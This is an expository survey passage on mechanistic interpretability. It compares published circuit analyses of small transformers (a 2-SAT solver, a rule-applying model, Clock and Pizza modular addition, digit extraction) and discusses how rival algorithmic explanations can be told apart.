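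Proving that a model is accurate does not prove that it follows the stated steps, since the brute-force proof establishes accuracy without relying on them. Gross and colleagues therefore consider a proof's length and tightness together, because a proof that is both short and tight has to use some real structure in the weights. This makes the description hard to dismiss as an invention, but another description could use the same structure and yield an equally good proof.

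## Two small transformers worked from graph to procedure

Two studies of small transformers try to explain a whole model from input to answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) explains the logical-formula model whose errors appeared in the last section. It is an early version of the paper that set out the four axioms. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) explains a model that learns a rule from an example and applies it to new symbols. Both papers state a procedure, but only Palumbo and colleagues ran theirs inside the model.

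### A transformer that tries truth assignments

The task, 2-satisfiability (2-SAT), is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. A formula is a list of clauses such as "(a or not b)", each with two literals (variables or their negations). It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Palumbo and colleagues used formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. Their model has two layers, or blocks, and gives its answer at the last of 41 tokens. It is right 99.76% of the time.

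A programmer would normally solve 2-SAT by following implications. The clause "(not a or b)" means "if a then b", and a formula is unsatisfiable if chains of these implications force a variable to be both true and false. But five variables have only $2^5 = 32$ possible assignments, so trying them all works too. Both methods give the same answer on every formula, so we can't tell from the model's accuracy which one it uses.

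The attention patterns gave the first clue. Within the first block, a later position in each clause reads the clause's earlier literal, and in the second block the final token reads from the positions where the two literals have come together. This suggests that the first block parses the formula into clauses and the second evaluates them. The rest of the analysis concerns 34 units in the second block's MLP. Whether one of these units is active depends on which of the 32 assignments satisfy the formula. The procedure has three steps:

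1. Parse the formula into its ten clauses.
2. For each of the 34 units, use the clauses to decide whether the unit is on.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if at least one unit is on (a logical OR).

A single unit can easily check an assignment. It starts with a positive value and subtracts a large amount for every clause the assignment makes false, so it stays positive only if the assignment satisfies every clause. The real units are less tidy, and most of the difficulty lies in step 2.

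Palumbo and colleagues described that step in two ways. In the *disjunction-only* description, each unit has a list of assignments and is on if at least one of them satisfies the formula. In the *decision-tree* description, each unit has a series of yes-or-no questions about assignments, and a "no" can count towards turning the unit on. A tree can therefore express conditions that a list cannot, such as "this assignment satisfies the formula but that one does not".

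### Ten clauses by hand

Here is a formula of the size the model handles:

```
(a or b)      (a or not b)      (not a or not b)   (not a or c)   (not c or not d)
(d or not e)  (b or c)          (not b or not e)   (a or d)       (c or e)
```

Step 1 produces the list of ten clauses. Step 2 depends on which assignments satisfy all of them. Writing T and F for the values of a, b, c, d and e in order, four of the 32 come out as follows:

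| Assignment | A clause it makes false |
|---|---|
| FFFFF | (a or b) |
| TFFFF | (not a or c) |
| TFTFT | (d or not e) |
| TFTFF | none |

No other assignment works. The first two clauses force a to be true, the third then makes b false, the fourth makes c true, the fifth makes d false and the sixth makes e false. (This is the implication method, which is quicker for a person than checking 32 rows.)

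The formula is satisfiable, but the two descriptions give different answers. TFTFF appears in the disjunction-only lists, so at least one unit is on and step 3 gives "satisfiable". No decision tree turns a unit on in response to TFTFF, so every unit is off and step 3 wrongly gives "unsatisfiable". The trees don't turn a unit on for TTTFT either.

### What the error rates measure

Palumbo and colleagues report each error rate as an upper bound with 95% confidence, so the rates they observed are slightly lower.

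| Test | Decision trees | Disjunctions only |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses read from the first block match the formula, ignoring the order of literals | no errors | no errors |
| First block replaced by the parsed clauses; answer changes | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Predicted units differ from the model's | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Procedure's final answer differs from the model's | 1.28% | 0.29% |

The first two rows do not involve the descriptions of the units, so their figures are the same in both columns.

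The first block's output contains all the clauses. Ignoring the order of the literals is reasonable, since "(a or b)" and "(b or a)" mean the same. But when Palumbo and colleagues replaced the block's output with activations built from the clauses alone, up to 4.2% of the model's answers changed, well above the model's own error rate of 0.24%. Some of what the second block uses must be missing from the replacement, which a test that only read the activations would not have shown. Perhaps the real activations carry more than the clauses, or the concretization map only roughly reproduces how the clauses are coded.

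The third row is strict because it counts a formula as an error if any of the 34 units is wrong. If errors were independent and equally common in every unit, an error rate of 18.2% would mean that each unit was wrong about 0.6% of the time, and 30.9% would mean about 1.1%. Both descriptions may therefore be quite good for any one unit, though they are wrong somewhere in the second block on a large minority of formulas.

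### Why the worse description gives better answers

The disjunction-only description is worse at predicting the units but better at predicting the answer. This is partly because step 3 uses an OR, so missing one unit does not change the answer if the description predicts another.

The lists of conditions supply the rest of the explanation, although Palumbo and colleagues do not spell it out. Together, the disjunctions cover all 32 assignments, so at least one predicted unit is on if some assignment satisfies the formula, and all are off if none does. The disjunction-only procedure therefore solves 2-SAT exactly and disagrees with the model only when the model is wrong. This happens on about 0.24% of formulas, which is consistent with the upper bound of 0.29%.

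Any other correct solver would get the same score, including one that follows implications and has nothing resembling the 34 units. We could also shuffle the disjunctions among the units, giving each unit another unit's list. The description of the units would then be wrong, but the final answers would be the same because an OR does not depend on the order of its inputs.

The decision trees do worse on the answer because they miss formulas that only TFTFF or TTTFT satisfies. Such formulas are presumably so rare that missing them barely lowers a tree's accuracy on its unit. The omission only shows up in the output, where no other unit compensates for it.

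The decision trees describe what the model computes in step 2 better than the disjunctions do, because they match its internal state more often. But their errors on the final answer show that a revised description would need to add the two missing assignments, without making the predictions for the units worse. Someone who saw only the last row of the table would have chosen the disjunctions and seen no reason to revise them.

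### Amplifying the units

Step 3 is also simpler than what the model does, because one active unit is not always enough to make the model answer "satisfiable".

Each unit raises the logit for "satisfiable" by its activation times a coefficient, and the coefficients are above 2.9. Attention can lower the same logit by up to 6. The units' activations often stay below 2. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1.5 and a coefficient of 2.9, and attention lowers the logit by the full 6:

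$$2.9 \times 1.5 - 6 = -1.65.$$

The unit is on, but the total favours "unsatisfiable". With the same coefficient, the activation alone would outweigh attention only if it were above about 2.07.

Palumbo and colleagues amplify the predicted units when they write them back into the model, so that a single unit's activation is large enough to determine the model's answer. Without amplification, the two descriptions had error rates of up to 24.9% and 13.5%.

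Amplification makes the substitution work, but the test then shows only that the later part of the model behaves like an OR when it receives strong signals. At ordinary strengths, that part adds up weighted activations and compares the total with a contribution from attention that varies between formulas. The model still gets nearly every formula right, so several units may fire together, or attention may lower the logit less when only one does. A more accurate step 3 would be a weighted sum with a threshold, and step 2 would then have to predict how active each unit is, not just whether it is on.

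### A transformer that applies a rule to new symbols

The transformer that Tang and colleagues studied has to work out a rule from the prompt. A typical prompt contains this information:

```
Question:  A S B
Colours:   A = red    B = blue    D = pink
Example:   B S D = pink blue pink
```

S is a function of the symbols on either side of it. In the example, it outputs the colour of the symbol on its right, then the one on its left, then the right again, so "A S B" should give "blue red blue". The colours and functions change from prompt to prompt, and the test prompts use combinations that did not occur in training, so the model can't rely on memorised answers. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had shown in 2023 that small transformers can learn this kind of task.

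The model has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt, and a decoder, which generates the answer one token at a time. Each has two layers with eight attention heads per layer. The decoder gets information about the prompt through *cross-attention* heads, which read the encoder's output. The model answers 94% of 2,000 test prompts correctly.

Tang and colleagues describe its algorithm in three steps, which they call unbind, rebind and produce. As a program, with positions counted from 1:

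```
# unbind: which position did each colour in the example's output come from?
slots = for each colour in "pink blue pink":
            the position of its symbol in "B S D"          # 3, 1, 3

# rebind: what colour does each position stand for now?
colour_at = for each symbol in "A S B" that has a colour:
            its position -> its colour                     # 1 -> red, 3 -> blue

# produce
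answer = for each s in slots: colour_at[s]                 # blue, red, blue
```

The program records the example as a pattern of positions and fills that pattern with new colours, so it never needs the meaning of S. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that linear probes trained on the model's activations could not identify the function better than chance. The function could still be encoded in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

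### The heads assigned to each step

The circuit has six main heads. The table follows them as the model produces the first token of the answer, "blue".

| Step | Head | Where it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbind | Primitive-Retrieval | From "pink" in the example's output to D in "B S D" | The position of D |
| Unbind | Function-Retrieval | From the same "pink" to S in "B S D" | The position of S |
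| Rebind | Question-Broadcast | From B in "B = blue" to B in the question | B's position in the question, 3 |
| Rebind | Primitive-Pairing | From "blue" to B in "B = blue" | The same position, 3 |
| Produce | RHS-Scanner | From the start of the answer to the first colour in the example's output | That colour's position in the pattern, 3 |
| Produce | Output | From the start of the answer to the colour labelled 3 | The colour itself, "blue" |

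For the next token, the RHS-Scanner Head moves to the second colour on the example's right-hand side (RHS), and the Output Head looks for a colour labelled 1.

A programmer could use the table to predict where each head will attend on a new prompt, which role names alone would not allow. The evidence is strongest for the Output Head. Over 90% of the time, for each of the first three tokens of an answer, it attends most strongly to the token that the model produces next. Its output also aligns with that token's unembedding vector, so the head copies the token it attends to.

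Tang and colleagues traced the other heads back from there with path patching. To find the two rebinding heads, they ablated all but one of the heads that feed the Output Head and checked how well the Output Head found the right token. To find the two retrieval heads, they ablated one head at a time. The first search is like restoring one input to a logic gate and the second is like removing one, so they have the same strengths and weaknesses as those tests do on OR and AND gates.

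They then checked what information the heads carry. The Question-Broadcast Head's outputs cluster by a symbol's position in the question, and the same clusters appear in the Primitive-Pairing Head's outputs and in the Output Head's keys. Ablating the Question-Broadcast Head together with a similar head eliminated the clusters downstream. On the query side, the two retrieval heads still supplied the position when every other encoder head was ablated, and ablating either one disrupted this position information.

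The retrieval heads pass on the positions of D and S in the whole prompt. The model has to compare these positions to determine that D is to the right of S, but how it does so is still a guess. Tang and colleagues suggest that the RHS-Scanner Head takes the difference. But the model encodes positions as sine and cosine waves, and it isn't obvious how a head would subtract one such code from another. An MLP between the retrieval heads and the scanner could do part of the comparison.

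However, the analysis leaves out all MLPs. Tang and colleagues justify this by citing the indirect-object study as evidence that MLPs matter less for this kind of task. That is weak support, because GPT-2 small lost its ability to do the indirect-object task when all the MLPs after the first one were ablated.

### The procedure was never substituted

In the main test of the procedure, Tang and colleagues used a prompt with the question "A S B". They swapped the position information of A and B inside the Question-Broadcast Head and froze the Output Head's queries. If the model follows the procedure, "red" should now carry the label 3 and "blue" the label 1, so the Output Head should attend to the other colour. It did, and randomly shuffling the position information did not have this systematic effect.

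This is close to an interchange intervention, but it changed the answers much less than it changed attention. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. If the answer depended only on this route, exchanging the two positions should make nearly every answer wrong when the two arguments have different colours. Tang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to other heads that do the same jobs, and report that removing any single head does little harm. That is plausible, and two such heads, which also write directly to the output, appear in their measurements. But the six heads still do not control the answer by themselves.

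None of the experiments replaced a head's output with the result of its stated operation. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives pseudocode for the task "for intuitive understanding" but reports no comparison between its output and the model's. The evidence that the subgraph is sufficient is also incomplete. Tang and colleagues define their circuit as one that can account for the behaviour by itself, but they do not report how often the model answers correctly with everything else ablated.

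Comparing the program's final answers with the model's would also have given little evidence that the model implements the program. The program solves the task, so it would disagree with the model mainly on the 6% of prompts that the model gets wrong, just as the disjunction-only procedure does for 2-SAT.

Prompts with the function symbol moved to the front are more informative. When Tang and colleagues changed "A S B" to "S A B", the model's accuracy dropped to chance. If we make the same change in the example, so that it reads "S B D = pink blue pink", the program's three steps still work by hand. The pattern becomes 3, 2, 3, and the answer is still "blue red blue". So the program is more general than what the model learned. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model always assumes the function symbol comes second, and a precise statement of the procedure would have to include that assumption.

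The basic mechanism does not seem to be specific to one training run. Tang and colleagues trained a second model, with three encoder and three decoder layers and four heads per layer, on functions of up to five arguments and answers of up to 16 tokens. It reached 96% accuracy, and they found the same heads in it, except that one head performed the roles of both Primitive-Pairing and Primitive-Retrieval. This supports their account of the wiring and the heads' roles, but it is not a substitution test either.

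### What each study showed and assumed

| | 2-SAT model | Rule-applying model |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | A chain of three stages, which follows from cutting the model between layers | Path patching found the links between heads; MLPs left out |
| Operations | All three stated as functions; the parser matches, the units match imperfectly, and the OR is a simplification | Reading patterns and position information measured for six heads; the comparison of positions assumed |
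| Sufficiency of the procedure | Tested by substitution, with up to 4.2% of answers changed at the first block and amplification needed for the units | Not tested; swapping one variable redirected attention but changed only some answers |

Tang and colleagues describe the circuit in more detail, because they identify which head does which job. Palumbo and colleagues make the stronger case for the procedure, partly because they replace everything the first block passes on, so no backup head inside that block can restore the original information. If a researcher replaced only the Question-Broadcast Head, the similar head beside it would still supply the positions.

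The same approach could work for the rule-applying model. Its decoder receives information about the prompt only through the encoder's output. A researcher could run the unbind and rebind steps as a program, build a vector for each token from its identity and the positions the program assigns to it, and give the decoder those vectors in place of the encoder's output. If the model's answers stayed the same, those two steps would be enough to replace the encoder, however many heads carry them out. If the answers changed, the researcher could add other information from the encoder's output, one piece at a time, until the model gave its original answers again.

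## Ruling out other procedures that fit the same evidence

Even if such a substitution succeeded, a different procedure might have passed the same test. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 modulo 12. Small transformers learn it almost perfectly, researchers can test them on every possible input, and there are several published accounts of how the trained networks do it.

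### The Fourier procedure

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 units, and it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. According to their account, the network turns addition into rotation. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number:

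1. The embedding represents $a$ as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and $b$ likewise.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them using two identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

4. The network adds these scores over several frequencies and picks the $c$ with the highest total.

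With a single frequency, $k=1$, the procedure computes 10 + 4 modulo 12 by placing each number 30° further round the circle than the last. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 4 is at 120°, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.87. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 and a sine of 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87 (after rounding), which is the point for 2, at 60°. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, directly opposite 2 on the circle, scores −1.

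With only one frequency, a small error can change the answer, because modulo 113 the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores about 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high on all of them. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 in total and the number just above it scores −1.97.

Nanda and colleagues checked most of these steps in the weights and activations. The embeddings have substantial components at only six frequencies, five of which are used later in the network. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five. When they projected the MLP's activations onto the ten directions this matrix reads, $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93.2–98.2% of the variance in each direction. Five terms of the form in step 3 explained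 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the real logits with those terms lowered the loss on unseen pairs. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it.

### When two sets of numbers count as equal

Palumbo and colleagues point out that this evidence tests the steps one at a time, so it would not show how errors build up. They therefore applied their four axioms to the same network, dividing it into the encoding, the sum of angles and the choice of answer.

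For the sum of angles, the perfect match mentioned earlier came from counting two states as equal if swapping them changed neither the procedure's answer nor the network's. Rounding to one decimal place instead gave an error rate of 1, the worst possible.

The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because this step outputs ten numbers and a mismatch in any one of them counts as an error. The variance figures from Nanda and colleagues imply typical errors of 0.1 to 0.2 on values that run from −1 to 1. If Palumbo and colleagues' fitted maps were about as accurate, the ten numbers would almost never all match when rounded to the nearest tenth. The network seems to hold approximate cosines plus some variation that rarely affects the answer.

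The perfect match is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because if states count as equal whenever they lead to the same answers, comparing intermediate states comes close to comparing answers. Suppose a network multiplied each cosine and sine by a positive number that varied from one input to the next, as some networks do with their cosines. The rule would treat the scaled values as equal to the unscaled ones as long as the scaling never changed an answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that grouping values this way limits how well the axioms can validate internal behaviour.

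### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention weights that were the same for every input. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but only the first followed the procedure above, which they call the Clock. The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Ordinary attention can do this because a head multiplies what it reads by a weight that depends on the input.

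The network with constant attention used a procedure they call the Pizza:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. The result is

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\right].$$

3. Double the angle, treating opposite points alike, to get

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\left[\cos(w(a+b)),\ \sin(w(a+b))\right].$$

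4. Score each possible answer as the Clock does.

All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc. Step 3 needs absolute values but no multiplication. For a point $(x, y)$, the quantity $|x|-|y|$ is positive near the horizontal axis and negative near the vertical one, on both sides of the centre, so it roughly follows the cosine of twice the point's angle. An MLP can compute $|x|$ as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$.

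The two procedures therefore give different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The table shows four sums that equal 2 modulo 12, again with one frequency.

| Sum | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
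| 8 + 6 | 210° | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 30° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling 30° gives 60°, the position of 2, and doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same position. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, and the Pizza cannot compute the right answer from it. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one need not be nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while the Clock network's accuracy was still perfect.

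They used two measurements to tell the procedures apart. One of them, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how the logits respond to small changes in $a$'s embedding and in $b$'s. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the responses are identical. In the Clock, the effect of changing $a$'s embedding depends on $b$, so the responses generally differ.

*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the logit of the right answer depends on $a-b$. If $L_{a,b}$ is that logit and $p$ is the modulus,

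$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d} \operatorname{std}\left(L_{a,b} : b-a=d\right)}{\operatorname{std}\left(L_{a,b} : \text{all } a,b\right)},$$

where std is the standard deviation and differences wrap round. In the Pizza, pairs the same distance apart get about the same logit, so $q$ is low.

| | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

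Zhong and colleagues also isolated one circle in the constant-attention network and compared the two formulas with the resulting logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, even though the network does not run the Clock procedure. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula could easily have concluded that it was roughly correct and dismissed the remaining variance as noise.

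The same reasoning supports the original account of the network that adds modulo 113. If that network were an exact Pizza, $\cos(w(a+b))$ could explain at most $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the variance in the MLP's output, because of the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. Nanda and colleagues measured at least 93%. But a Clock-like network can also deviate from the Clock's formula. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in their Clock-like network, the logit of the right answer varied with $a+b$, which the Clock does not predict. They suspect that the final step is imperfect when only one circle is left.

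### One template for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, those that leave 3 when divided by 7 form an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 form another. The only number in both cosets is 10, so the two remainders identify it.

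A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues use *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that a unit in the network responds to in nearly the same way. One of the circles in the Pizza network has frequency 17. Adding 7 to a number moves it 17 × 7 = 119 steps round that circle of 59, which is two full turns and one step. A unit at this frequency can therefore barely distinguish the right answer from the numbers 7 above and 7 below it. Another circle has frequency 3, where numbers 20 apart are close together because 3 × 20 = 60, one step more than a full turn.

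| Possible answer | Score at frequency 17 | Score at frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 too high | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| 20 too high | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.07 |

Each of the two frequencies narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer scores near the maximum on both. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of its score. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically.

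This account mostly describes the same networks in less detail. It requires several frequencies that agree on an answer, but it doesn't specify how the network combines $a$ and $b$, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. A network that runs the Clock and one that runs the Pizza can both follow the template, even though the Clock is the wrong description of the second. The template predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will learn, but predicting that 10 + 4 will be harder for a network than 1 + 1 requires knowing that it runs the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but someone who claims to know each node's operation still has to say which implementation the network uses.

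There may be one real disagreement, over how much of the multiplying attention does. Zhong and colleagues' Clock uses attention to multiply information from $a$ and $b$. McCracken and colleagues model a unit as adding the contributions of $a$ and $b$ before applying its nonlinear function. If this model fits networks with ordinary attention, attention does less of the multiplying than the Clock account suggests. One of their comparisons shows that inputs to units in Clock, Pizza and MLP networks look alike when $b$ is fixed at 5. This comparison can't distinguish multiplication from addition, because with $b$ fixed, both $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$ and $\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)$ trace a wave of the same frequency as $a$ varies.

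### Other operations and the choice of labels

Modular addition forms a *group*, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. Permutations, the ways of rearranging a list, form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the rotation idea to other groups, arguing that the network represents each member of the group as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In *Grokking group multiplication with cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal.

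A network could use cosets to solve the task. Suppose one permutation moves item 1 to place 4, and the next moves whatever is in place 4 to place 3. Together they move item 1 to place 3. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined permutation without multiplying any matrices. The coset method and matrix multiplication both always give the right answer, but one way to compare them, based on the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, is to turn each account into a proof of the network's accuracy and see which gives the tighter bound at the same proof length.

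The procedure a researcher identifies sometimes depends on how they label the data. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime had found that networks use every frequency, which made their algorithm look very different from the Clock. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and relabelled each number by its *discrete logarithm*, the exponent that 3 must be raised to in order to give that number. This turns multiplication into addition, because multiplying powers of 3 adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is $3^4$ and 5 is $3^5$, so 4 × 5 is $3^9$. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps modulo 7, so this is the same as $3^3$, or 6.

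With the numbers in their usual order, none of the network's 512 MLP units responded mainly to a single frequency. After relabelling, 496 did, and the embedding had four key frequencies. The activations hadn't changed, so the apparent complexity came from the original labels. In follow-up experiments, about 80% of training runs with different random seeds showed the same mechanism, and the rest remain unexplained. Nguyen does not claim that no other algorithm is possible. Many units respond to the sum of the two logarithms, as in a Clock, but Nguyen reports neither of the measurements that Zhong and colleagues used to distinguish a Clock from a Pizza.

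### Listing every explanation of a small network

Researchers have proposed rival accounts of modular addition one at a time. Méloux and colleagues instead studied networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates. For the XOR network described earlier, pairing each of the 85 working subgraphs with its possible interpretations gives 45,543 complete explanations.

They also searched in the other direction, starting with each of the two XOR procedures compared at the start and looking for neurons that could hold its variables. They counted an assignment of variables to neurons as perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. They found 159 perfect assignments in total, including some for each procedure. Two different procedures can both pass in one network because the search may assign their variables to different neurons or separate 0 from 1 at different activation values.

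They then trained many more networks on simple logic gates. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The median found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had a unique circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had a unique assignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

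These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree about procedures. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. That makes sense for claims about where the algorithm runs, but not for claims about its steps. The XOR procedures, however, are different algorithms, and both passed.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, one of which is that multiple explanations do no harm if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change an output, but it doesn't establish that the network runs a particular algorithm. Explanations that agree on the tested inputs may also disagree on new ones.

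Preferring the simplest explanation did not solve the problem either, because it still left more than one candidate in the experiments. It is also hard to see why needing one more neuron than a rival would make an explanation false. A stricter test would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify leaving out any component. This seems more promising, because an explanation that covers three neurons would also have to account for what the other neurons are doing.

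They also suggest that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. That comparison applies only when no experiment can separate the rival explanations. The Clock and Pizza algorithms predict different logits, so the right measurement can distinguish them.

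The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in its last layers, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

### Why it costs more to rule out smaller circuits

Researchers can calculate how much evidence they need for a claim about the size of a circuit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu and colleagues define circuit size using interchange interventions, which replace components' activations on one input with their activations on a second input. Circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose replacement makes the output follow the second input more than, say, 90% of the time.

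Thirty recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, learned to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. Ten had a circuit size of two, nineteen of three and one of four. On the names task, GPT-2 small needed three heads at the 90% threshold. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two each. At a 95% threshold, some of these five needed two heads and others three.

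(Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task has 26 heads because it answers a different question. They asked which heads can do the task when all the others are ablated. Here the rest of the model keeps running, and only heads at the last token count.)

Finding one working set of three heads proves that three are enough for GPT-2 small, but proving that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out 144 single heads and 10,296 pairs. Confirming that a set passes also takes more interventions when its success rate is closer to the threshold. With a 90% threshold, a set that succeeds 92% of the time needs about four times as many interventions as one that succeeds 94% of the time.

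He and colleagues tested this on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using up to three tasks per model. Before each test, they recorded the claim, the sets of heads that might satisfy it and the predicted number of interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of heads no larger than a given size is enough, using a test designed to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time. Certification took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range.

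Ruling out each head on its own took about 1,000 interventions. Ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000, or only about two per pair, presumably because most pairs fail badly. The common practice of measuring the result on a batch of prompts takes less computation but is unreliable. With 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time, largely because a search over many sets tends to select those that scored well by chance.

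A certified circuit size does not identify the procedure a model uses. Two networks may each have a two-unit circuit whose units perform different operations, and the same procedure may occupy two heads in one model and three in another. Small differences can also push a set across the threshold. In one language model, the circuit size at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same. The interchangeable Pythia circuits are another reason not to infer different mechanisms from different graphs. The paper's title is therefore right if "mechanism" means how many components carry the answer, but the experiments do not show that the models run different algorithms.

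### Designing a test around the rivals

The most useful experiment is one where the rival procedures predict different results. In an extreme example from He and colleagues, two small networks, one recurrent and one feed-forward, have exactly the same output probabilities at the moment of response. No number of such input–output trials can tell them apart, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

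Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, designed a test of this kind for a transformer that extracts digits. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, it must output

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

The formula suggests a four-stage procedure: compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, and take the remainder modulo $B$. For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, dividing by 16 and rounding down gives 15, and 15 modulo 16 is 15. The models got 99.83% of new examples right.

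Linear probes at the $D$ token recovered $B^D$ almost exactly and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96, which seemed at first to confirm the four stages. But probes also easily recovered part of the same quantities from untrained networks, which shows that a probe can find a quantity before the network has learned to use it.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the position of $D$. If the output positions read the quotient, changing $N$, $B$ or $D$ should affect them, but if they read only $D$, changing $N$ or $B$ should make no difference. The researchers ran the network on a second input that differed in one of the three values, and replaced what the output positions read from $D$'s position with the corresponding information from that run. For example, if the second input has $N=100$, its quotient is 6, so a network that passes the quotient along this route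 should now answer 6 instead of 15.

| What differs in the second input | Prediction if the route carries the quotient | Prediction if it carries only $D$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | answer changes | answer stays | stayed in every case |
| $B$ | answer changes | answer stays | stayed in every case |
| $D$ | answer changes | answer changes | matched the second input in 99.84% of cases |

A test that varied only $D$ would have supported both hypotheses. The result excludes the four-stage procedure only along this route. A further search found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions by mostly separate paths. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the network combines them there, so some version of the four stages could still happen at the end.

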